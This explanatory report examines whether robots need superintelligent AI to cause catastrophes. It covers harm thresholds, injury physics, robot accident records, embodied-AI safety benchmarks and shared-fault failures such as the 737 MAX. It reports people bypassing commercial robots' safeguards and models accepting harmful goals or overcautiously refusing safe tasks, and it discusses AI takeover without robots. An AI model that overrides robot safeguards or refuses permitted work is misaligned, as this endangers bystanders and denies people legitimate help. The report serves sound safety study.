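# Whether physically dangerous robot scenarios require superintelligent AI

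## What the question asks

Robots are computer-controlled machines that sense and act on their surroundings. Some weld car bodies, deliver parcels or patrol public spaces, and others carry weapons. People have worried for about a century that robots might cause a catastrophe. A common reply is that they could do so only if they were directed by a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than the best human minds. On this view, a robot without such an AI is a workplace hazard for safety engineers and insurers to deal with, and could not threaten a city or humanity.

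Whether that reply is right may depend on the size of the disaster. Testing it requires definitions of five loosely used words and a scale for the harm.

### The terms

A machine does not have to be intelligent to count as a robot. In its standard robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy in moving itself, handling things or positioning them. Autonomy here means only that the machine can use its current state and sensor readings to do its intended task without human intervention. A factory welding arm that finds the seam with a camera is therefore a robot, but ISO classes a manipulator that a person steers remotely the whole time as a "robotic device" instead. A draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025) keeps this definition and adds a note that a mobile robot can have remote control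 as well as autonomous operation, so a drone that can fly itself is still a robot while a pilot controls it. A robot also need not look human, since the vocabulary includes tracked, wheeled and wearable robots as well as humanoids.

*Embodied AI* is AI that controls a physical body and so acts directly on the world. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where two older technologies overlap: classical robots, many of which cannot reason, and software agents, which mostly lack a body. One of their examples is GR00T N1, a model for controlling robots from the chip maker NVIDIA. They admit that the term is partly a marketing device for setting new products apart from ordinary robotics. It still describes a real class of machines, those whose movements come from a trained model rather than a fixed program.

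*Narrow AI* does one kind of task, such as navigation or target recognition, and sometimes does it better than people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a well-known ranking of AI systems that puts AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish at the highest performance level, where a system outperforms every human, but still classes both as narrow. A robot's program could likewise fly or aim better than any pilot alive and still be narrow AI, not superintelligence.

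*General AI*, or AGI, is AI that can do about any intellectual task a human can. Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, is a candidate, but people disagree about whether it or any other existing system qualifies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models already reach a kind of AGI, because Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. However, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class today's systems as narrow. That label seems a poor fit for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and proves theorems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) takes what is probably the most defensible position, that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet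 general enough.

The usual test for AGI does not include physical ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a frequently used framework by Morris and colleagues, in which physical ability makes a system more general but is not a precondition. Some earlier writers had more physical work in mind. Gubrud's 1997 definition, one of many collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), required AI that could be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

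*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and research. Nobody has built such a system. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain. Their definition is also stricter than most writers' because it requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

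The claim that only a superintelligence could make robots catastrophically dangerous is fairly modest if superintelligence means an intellect somewhat above the best human. The claim is very strong if the term means an intellect that outclasses a whole research field, because it then implies that an AI with the ability of one good general, in command of a large force of armed machines, could not cause a catastrophe.

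### Two claims that people run together

The claim that dangerous robots need a superintelligence is separate from the claim that a dangerous superintelligence needs robots. Either could be true while the other is false.

Dangerous robots do not need a superintelligence if a software fault, a narrow program or a person giving orders can make them kill on the scale in question. Whether a superintelligence needs robots to be dangerous is a separate question, which depends on what it could do through computer networks, money and persuasion. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it could do a great deal. He calls the idea that an AI takeover requires robots a misconception that the media and Hollywood have spread, and he points out that the most damaging people in history were not the physically strongest but gained power by convincing others with words. If Ord is right, a superintelligence might be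 dangerous without robots, but we could not conclude anything from this about a swarm of armed drones that no superintelligence controls.

Even if the serious AI risks do not depend on robots, it does not follow that robots pose no serious risk. People can easily make this mistake if they confuse what a superintelligence could do without robots with what robots could do without a superintelligence.

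Existing AI systems can also have strong intellectual abilities without having strong physical ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares the best AI results with human baselines. AI has passed the expert baseline on a test of graduate-level science, but household tasks are still among those where people outperform robots. (The scores come from different tests, so they cannot be compared with one another, and AI results date quickly.) *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that an AI system might worry national security officials yet not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics forecasts out of their study of the path to superintelligence, though they grant that an AI's interfaces with the world will matter greatly. They add that an advanced AI could in principle inhabit a large swarm of robotic bodies spread over great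 distances, which does not mean that a superintelligence would need to.

Fiction and scholarship have long linked dangerous robots with advanced intelligence. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, and its manufactured workers grow more capable and then revolt. Later films also combined a hostile mind with a dangerous machine, as in the spaceship computer HAL 9000 (1968) and the Terminator (1984). The scholarly literature began with the mind alone. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again. The argument extends easily to robots, since a mind that can design any machine can design a body. In a 2000 essay,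 the computer scientist Bill Joy named superintelligent robots as a danger to human survival. Nick Bostrom took up Good's idea in 2014 and, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts, replaced "ultraintelligence" with "superintelligence". Neither the fiction nor the theory gave people much reason to think about a catastrophe that unintelligent robots might cause.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

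"Catastrophe" can mean sixty dead in an afternoon or the end of the species, and the need for superintelligence may well differ between the two. Four levels are enough to keep the cases apart:

- a few deaths;
- a mass-casualty event, in which one event kills or seriously injures dozens of people or more;
- a global catastrophe, with millions of deaths or the collapse of civilisation;
- an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

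Legislators and scholars have published tests close to each level, though for other purposes. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers the two lower levels. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. Under the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, developers must report any "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person.

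The same law sets a much higher threshold for "catastrophic risk", which requires a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The number 50 is largely arbitrary, since an earlier draft, which the California Assembly analysed while the bill was in committee, set it at more than 100.

The headcount is also only part of the legal test. The incident must involve a frontier model, which the law defines as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.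 Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. If a fault in a small navigation program caused a fleet of driverless lorries to kill sixty people, the incident would meet the headcount but fall outside the definition, as would a lawful federal military operation with drones. SB 53 therefore supplies a reasonable number for a mass-casualty event, but it is not a general law on robot disasters.

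The usual figure for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, but its source is less exact than later citations suggest. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately left the definition vague between those figures. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, restated the definition as events that cause "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more", and so turned a clear example into something like a threshold. A disaster with two million deaths is a global catastrophe on the four-level scale above, but it falls in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left open.

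Bostrom and Cirkovic's book also contains the strictest test, which is whether a risk is existential. They define an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. Because the harm must be permanent, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors' descendants recover would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

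These levels are far apart. Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the number in the California law, so evidence that robots could kill fifty people barely supports the claim that they could kill ten million. But killing on that scale does not necessarily require great intelligence. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, the Taiping Rebellion and both world wars. Germs caused the first two and human organisation caused the rest, all without AI.

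### Four conditions for robot harm

Others have sorted AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is. Asking what has to happen in the physical world leaves the amount of intelligence open until the end, which is an advantage when that amount is the point in dispute. The following breakdown is this report's own and not a standard taxonomy:

1. *Capacity*: the machines have enough mass, speed, force or explosive to hurt people.
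2. *Trigger*: something turns that capacity on people, whether an error, a human or the AI itself.
3. *Numbers*: many machines act together.
4. *Failure to stop*: nobody halts, disarms or destroys the machines in time.

A dangerous error can be simple. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not work out that the glass will slide and break. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) identifies several ways in which choices that make sense as instructions, and behaviour that is safe at each step, can still end in physical harm. For example, what an instruction means may not match what the physical situation allows. When a human is the trigger, no error is needed. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which people bypassed the safeguards of commercially available robots, which could let an attacker order a deliberate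 collision. The machine needs something like an aim of its own only when the AI itself is the trigger, and how intelligent it would then have to be is a separate question.

Many robots can also cause harm together without a mastermind directing them. In another example from Perlo and colleagues, a swarm of robots gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. The robots act at the same time and for the same reason, but none of them intends anything.

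If N machines each kill r people an hour for t hours, the death toll is N × r × t, so a smaller force would have to kill faster or for longer to reach the same toll. At an invented rate of one death per machine per hour, fifty-one machines would pass the California headcount within an hour, and ten thousand machines would kill ten million people in a thousand hours, or about six weeks. This assumes that no machine breaks down or runs out of fuel or ammunition, and that nobody flees, hides or shoots back. Real conditions would be much harder for the attacker, so the calculation understates the difficulty.

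One machine with a large enough bomb, or in control of a chemical plant, could kill dozens of people by itself. "Many machines" is therefore a strict requirement only where each machine can do limited damage.

The levels of harm differ most in how long people have to stop the machines. For a death on a factory floor, the emergency stop has to fail for a second or two. For ten million deaths, armies and governments have to fail for weeks, or the machines have to kill much faster than one person an hour. For extinction, people have to keep failing until the machines have reached every survivor. The strongest arguments that superintelligence is needed concern how machines could keep killing for that long while people try to stop them.

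## How a single robot can injure or kill

Like any other machine, a robot can hurt people by hitting them, crushing them against a wall, falling on them or dropping what it is carrying. A robot with no AI can do all of these things. AI matters when it decides where and when the robot moves, because an ordinary movement at the wrong moment may kill someone.

### Force, speed and stored energy

How badly a blow hurts depends on its energy and how abruptly the body absorbs it. A mass m moving at speed v carries ½mv² of energy, so an arm moving twice as fast hits with four times the energy. The average force is that energy divided by the distance over which the impact stops the arm. The forehead gives by only a few millimetres, so a blow there is worse than the same blow to the thigh.

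Robots also store energy while they stand still, in hydraulic pressure, springs, batteries and raised weights. A humanoid's own body is a raised weight, and if the robot falls it releases

energy = mass × gravity × drop,

where gravity is 9.81 m/s² and the drop is the distance that the centre of mass descends. A small humanoid of 32 kg whose centre of mass drops 0.6 m releases 32 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 190 joules (J). A large one of 91 kg that drops 0.9 m releases about 800 J. A 5 kg dumb-bell would have to fall about 4 m to deliver 190 J and about 16 m to deliver 800 J.

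A person underneath would not absorb all 190 J, since the floor and the robot's frame absorb part of it. But the head of a toppling robot moves faster than its centre. The top of a uniform rod 1.2 m long, a crude model of the small humanoid, hits the ground at about 6 m/s, or more than 20 km/h. If all 190 J went into a collision that stopped the robot within 2 cm, the average force would be 9,500 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a small car.

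Engineers allow far less than this where robots work beside people. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and a 2016 companion document, ISO/TS 15066, covers arms that share a workspace with people. According to *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, ISO/TS 15066 defines the permitted ways of working together and tabulates the force, pressure and energy that the human body can tolerate. An arm may stop when someone enters its space, slow down as they approach, or let them guide it by hand. It may also keep moving and touch people if every contact stays below the tabulated limits.

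Those limits are low because they are set to prevent pain as well as injury. A robot that traps someone against a surface may press with at most 65 N on the face (about the weight of 6.6 kg), 130 N on the forehead and 140 N on the chest. A brief blow from which the person can recoil may reach twice the trapping limit on most of the body, but not on the head.

The chest limit shows why robots that work beside people are slow. ISO/TS 15066 models the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 N/m. A spring under a force F stores energy F²/2k, so the 280 N limit for a brief blow corresponds to about 1.6 J. An arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kg reaches that limit at about 0.6 m/s, slower than walking pace. The fall of the small humanoid releases about 120 times as much energy. The comparison is rough because a fall spreads its energy over several contacts, but no plausible correction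 would bring a falling humanoid within the limits.

The danger of a contact also depends on more than force, since a push that is harmless from a padded hand may be lethal from a blade. A force of 65 N on a point of one square millimetre produces a pressure of 6,500 N/cm², about sixty times the limit for the face. A robot could therefore stab someone without exceeding its force limit if its software did not account for what was in its gripper.

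### Why cutting the power can make things worse

The usual last resort with a dangerous machine is to cut its power. This works on a fixed arm because brakes lock the joints when the motors lose current and the bolted base keeps the arm upright. A walking robot stays up only by constantly correcting its balance. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* points out that a power interruption or a faulty joint in mid-movement can make it fall. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* quotes Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, as saying that when somebody cuts the power to a humanoid, "it can fall over and crush you".

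One remedy is to keep people away. Humanoid.guide reports that Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, runs its robots inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Another remedy is to lower the robot before it can fall. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If kneeling cut the large humanoid's possible drop from 0.9 m to 0.3 m, a fall would release about 270 J instead of 800 J.

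Neither remedy has a settled standard yet. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 focus on robot arms, and that ISO 25785-1, a standard for humanoids that will cover falls, is still under development. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and also found that the main safety standards lag behind the technology.

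### The accident record

Robots have killed people for decades, but rarely. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the federal census of fatal workplace injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years, or about three every two years (Layne 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). A robot struck the worker in 78% of the cases, and 83% involved stationary robots, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. Many of the victims were maintaining a robot, which often takes workers inside the fence that normally protects them.

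*NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) reports an older, higher NIOSH figure of 61 robot-related workplace deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's period covers those years and two more, so he must have used a narrower definition or excluded some cases. By either count, robots killed fewer than three American workers a year on average.

A robot can kill someone by making a routine movement while that person is in the way. Claims Journal (2019) describes two such deaths, drawing on a NIOSH programme that investigates workplace deaths. In Michigan in 1984, a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator between its rear end and a safety pole. In 2001, a worker put his head beneath a robot to inspect a moulding machine, and the robot rotated and caught his head against the frame. Neither account suggests that the robot did anything unusual.

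Serious injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers file with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly resulting in amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly resulting in broken legs and feet. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* acknowledges that injuries from newer machines are poorly documented and have no standard classification code, so such figures probably miss some of them.

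These records mainly cover machines that repeat programmed movements. A different kind of failure killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, when a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software did.

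The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which should have been enough time to brake, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never recognized that she was walking into the car's lane. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The car was traveling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

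People had removed or neglected the other safeguards. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its self-driving system was in control, and relied on a safety driver to handle emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. None of this required much intelligence, and a simpler program that braked for any object in its path might have saved the pedestrian. The crash was fatal because a two-tonne car at that speed carries about 300,000 J, nearly 400 times as much energy as the large humanoid releases in a fall.

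Three humanoid incidents drew attention in September and October 2026, and the accounts mention no injuries. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) relays a Reuters report of the best attested one, in which a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration in China and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt, and the robot ended with what looked like a bow. The bow and the remote control suggest that the robot was performing a set martial-arts routine and the developer was standing too close, but the footage is not conclusive.

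Adevărul also describes a humanoid robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. After a customer pushed it, it soon moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff stopped it. The movements could have come from a programmed sequence, a reaction to its contact sensors or a person with a remote control, so the video does not show that the robot decided to attack anyone.

In the other incident, a robot fell. On 22 October, a day after the Chinese company Unitree launched its H2-X humanoid for security patrols and rescue work, the robot lost its balance while landing a sideways jump on stage in Hangzhou, and its lower right leg came off. Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026) takes the story from the technology site TechNode, which adds that such landings can put thousands of newtons of force on a humanoid's legs. Unitree's promotional videos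 show the H2-X denting car doors with its kicks. A robot that kicks that hard can break bones, whether a capable program, a crude one or a person controls it.

### When a harmless instruction is dangerous

Some robots get their plans from a language model, a general-purpose model that takes instructions in ordinary language. Even when the motors and sensors work and the user means no harm, such a robot can still fail because the model misjudges the physical situation. For example, someone might ask it to put a glass of water on a desk where the only free space is beside a live socket. Feng and colleagues explain that checking the wording cannot catch such a case, because the instruction contains nothing harmful.

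Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, illustrates how these systems divide planning from motor control. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that watches video, talks to people and plans tasks of several steps. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words into motor commands. In their survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Boyang Ma and colleagues argue that a sensible plan can be wrong for its physical setting because language leaves out force, friction, timing and uncertainty. They add that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in a slightly different one, so nobody can approve an action once and for all.

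Early tests of such robots mostly measured whether they would refuse an openly dangerous order. SafeAgentBench (2024) included 750 simulated household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the systems rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In another test, AGENTSAFE, some models with strong perception almost never refused, so recognising a hazard evidently did not make them avoid it.

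IS-Bench (2025) comes closer to testing whether a robot can cause harm while following a harmless instruction. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks and checks whether the robot takes each precaution at the right point in the task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) explains that the instructions are neutrally worded and the danger develops as the surroundings change. A robot therefore cannot pass simply by refusing. When told to reason about safety first, the models acted more safely but completed fewer tasks.

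#### What the ASIMOV tests found

The original version of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests used hospital injury reports to create questions about what is safe or desirable. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, two leading models of the time, agreed with the reference answers about 90% of the time. Their common sense about injury was already fairly good on written questions.

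The second version, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tests whether that common sense survives contact with images, video and the limits of a particular robot. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, based on reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likeliest injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk.
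- 287 short generated videos in which a safe situation may turn dangerous. The model has to say what could go wrong and when a robot could last have prevented it.
- 164 generated images, each with a rule about the robot's body. For instance, a robot that can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two has to point to the objects it can safely pick up.

Human raters supplied the reference answers, and Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which the raters disagreed too much.

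The three largest models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Scores fell as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do. The best score for judging an action's effect was 74%. On video, GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. The models did worst on rules about the robot's body, pointing to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

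Timing was also a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last chance to intervene differed from the human answer by an average of 0.75 seconds. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers 75 cm in that time, and an object that slips from a gripper at table height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

These results do not mean that a robot running GPT-5 would injure someone four times in ten, because the model was pointing to objects in pictures, such as an overweight box, rather than lifting them. Many of the rules also protect the robot more than the people around it, and the results date from September 2025. Training can reduce the weakness, at least on the test itself. After Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on only 200 further examples, it broke fewer rules than any of the major models.

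#### Newer models, and a harder test

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and asked more of them. Its test has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images from a job in progress. The model has to choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences, it can also choose to recover from a mistake or call a human. It then has to identify the risk and propose a workable next action, and it passes only if it gets all three parts right. A model that correctly decides to take precautions when handing over a knife still fails if its proposed action leaves the blade pointing at the other person.

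Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. The failures are more informative than the totals, and the table shows their range using four of the sixteen models. "Went ahead wrongly" is the share of cases in which the model carried on when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a human.

| Model, on image sequences | Fully correct | Accepted a harmful goal | Went ahead wrongly | Held back from a safe task |
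|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9% | 5.1% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 83.5% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

The leading general models rarely carried on regardless of danger. More often, they were too cautious, or saw the risk and handled it badly. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised that a job needed precautions and why, it proposed an inadequate way of doing it 27.1% of the time. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model built specifically for robots, carried on in nearly nine out of ten cases where it should not have. This matters because robots often need a small, fast model that runs on board. Jindal and colleagues had already found that smaller versions of the big models were generally worse at judging danger.

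Within this range, more capable models seem to be safer, contrary to the fear of superintelligent robots, because the danger comes from too little judgement. But better reasoning does not prevent every failure, as GPT-6 Astra shows, and extra training can replace one fault with another. When Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, both stopped accepting harmful goals in the sequences, but they also held back from 71.9% of the safe tasks.

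The test has weaknesses. A video generator made the images, since staging real accidents would be dangerous, and no robot moved during the test. GPT-5 marked the answers, although it agreed with human markers about 93% of the time. Some answers can also be guessed from the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-image tasks right without the image, compared with 50.3% with it. When three experts relabelled a sample, their majority answer matched the reference response in more than 90% of cases, so ambiguous questions probably explain only a small part of the models' failures.

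#### From judgement to movement

A robot can complete its tasks reliably and still endanger people nearby. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes table-top control programs that completed more than 90% of their tasks but behaved unsafely in 18–28% of attempts. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. In a trial on real hardware, researchers let a leading model steer a robot's hand directly and stopped when its unsafe actions damaged the equipment. Researchers have also deliberately made robots of this kind act harmfully.

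Google addresses this by having the reasoning model supervise the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, for this role. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model must refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, withhold tasks that the movement model is unlikely to manage, and ask a human when the situation is unclear. Hansen and Xu, who call Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google's safest robotics model, report that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear.

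Google DeepMind is more guarded elsewhere. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops work when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. Read strictly, this rules out many of the tasks people want humanoid robots to do.

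The caution is reasonable given the requirements of conventional safety engineering. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions from level a to level e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. At best, the language models make several wrong decisions in every hundred. The two rates have different units and many wrong decisions hurt nobody, but the gap is wide enough that a separate, simpler system should probably have final control over whether the machine stops.

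### What limits the toll of one machine

Most robots can only hurt people within reach, usually one at a time. The 77 American accidents from 2015 to 2022 caused 93 injuries, about 1.2 each. After the first injury, other people step back and somebody stops the machine, as the shop staff did in Saratov. A robot that keeps going will drain its battery, which Unitree says lasts about three hours in the standard H2 and up to eight in the H2-X. It may also break, as the H2-X did after one bad landing.

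A heavy vehicle is the main exception. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a 19-tonne lorry through a crowd and killed 86 people, well above the California threshold of fifty deaths. A driverless lorry of that size could kill as many, but only if it reached a dense crowd and kept driving through it after the first impact. An ordinary fault is unlikely to cause both. Someone could deliberately aim the lorry at a crowd, and that would not require an intelligent machine. The other exception is the robot mentioned earlier, with a bomb or a chemical plant, whose toll would depend on the explosive or the chemicals.

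A single robot cannot plausibly do much more harm than this by its own force. At the invented rate of one death an hour from the earlier calculation, a robot that never stopped for charging or repairs would need more than 1,100 years to kill ten million people.

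## How harm spreads from one machine to many

Manufacturers run large numbers of robots on the same software, so a dangerous fault in one robot is often present in all of them. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one fault, update or intrusion makes many machines fail at the same time. This is probably the simplest way for robots that can each kill only one or two people to kill hundreds together. The robots do not have to be intelligent or communicate with one another.

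### Separate faults and shared faults

An example with invented figures shows the difference between machines that fail separately and machines that fail together. Suppose a million robots are in use, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a fault that kills someone. If the faults are independent, meaning that a fault in one robot does not make a fault in another more likely, the robots kill one person a day on average. The chance of exactly k deaths on a given day is roughly

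P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. This is the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events, with an average of 1. It gives a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. The chance of fifty or more deaths in a day is about 1 in 10⁶⁵, so in practice it would never happen.

Now suppose the manufacturer also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of sending out a bad update that makes one robot in a thousand kill someone. This adds only 0.1 expected deaths a year (1,000 deaths × 1/10,000), compared with 365 from the independent faults, but if the update did go out, all 1,000 deaths would happen in a single event.

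Accident statistics would probably give no warning of a bad update. Over ten years, the independent faults would kill about 3,650 people, and there would be a 99.9% chance that no bad update had gone out. For the same reason, the small number of American workers killed by robots since 1992 is evidence that ordinary robot accidents are rare, but it is little evidence of how likely a shared failure is or how much harm one would do.

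A manufacturer can reduce the danger by trying each update on a small share of its robots first. If it sent the bad update to 1% of the fleet, or 10,000 robots, about ten people would die instead of 1,000. This works only if the fault appears during the trial, and a fault that occurs only in freezing weather would not appear in a summer trial.

Backup systems also protect people less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Suppose a robot has two emergency stops, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million uses. But if 5% of each stop's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bug in shared code, both fail about once in 20,000 uses, or fifty times as often.

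### What robots share

Robots can share a fault even if different companies made them. Feng and colleagues divide an embodied AI system into four layers: the hardware, the system software that runs it, the algorithms for perception and decision-making, and the cloud services and data that support them. The cloud layer can connect a fleet to one update service and one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. They stress that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. A flaw in a foundation model could therefore affect the movements of every robot that uses it.

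A supplier can spread a fault by delivering a bad batch of sensors to several manufacturers. Robots with no defect in the ordinary sense can also fail together if they all meet the same unusual situation and respond identically. An intruder who controls the service that sends commands to a fleet may not have to break into each robot separately.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The deadliest well-documented example of a shared automation fault comes from aviation. Pilots fly an airliner, so it is not a robot in the usual sense, but its flight computer can move parts of the aircraft without their command. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push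 the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one, so a false reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down unnecessarily.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia in October 2018. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser controls, which saved the aircraft. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log.

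The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed another 157 people.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The second assumption looks optimistic, since a Boeing test pilot had responded too slowly in a simulator. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Boeing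 delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash, bringing the fleet to 387.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and it was still out of service when the House committee published its final report (Fox Business, *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*). The FAA insisted that MCAS take data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service (KSL, *US House report*).

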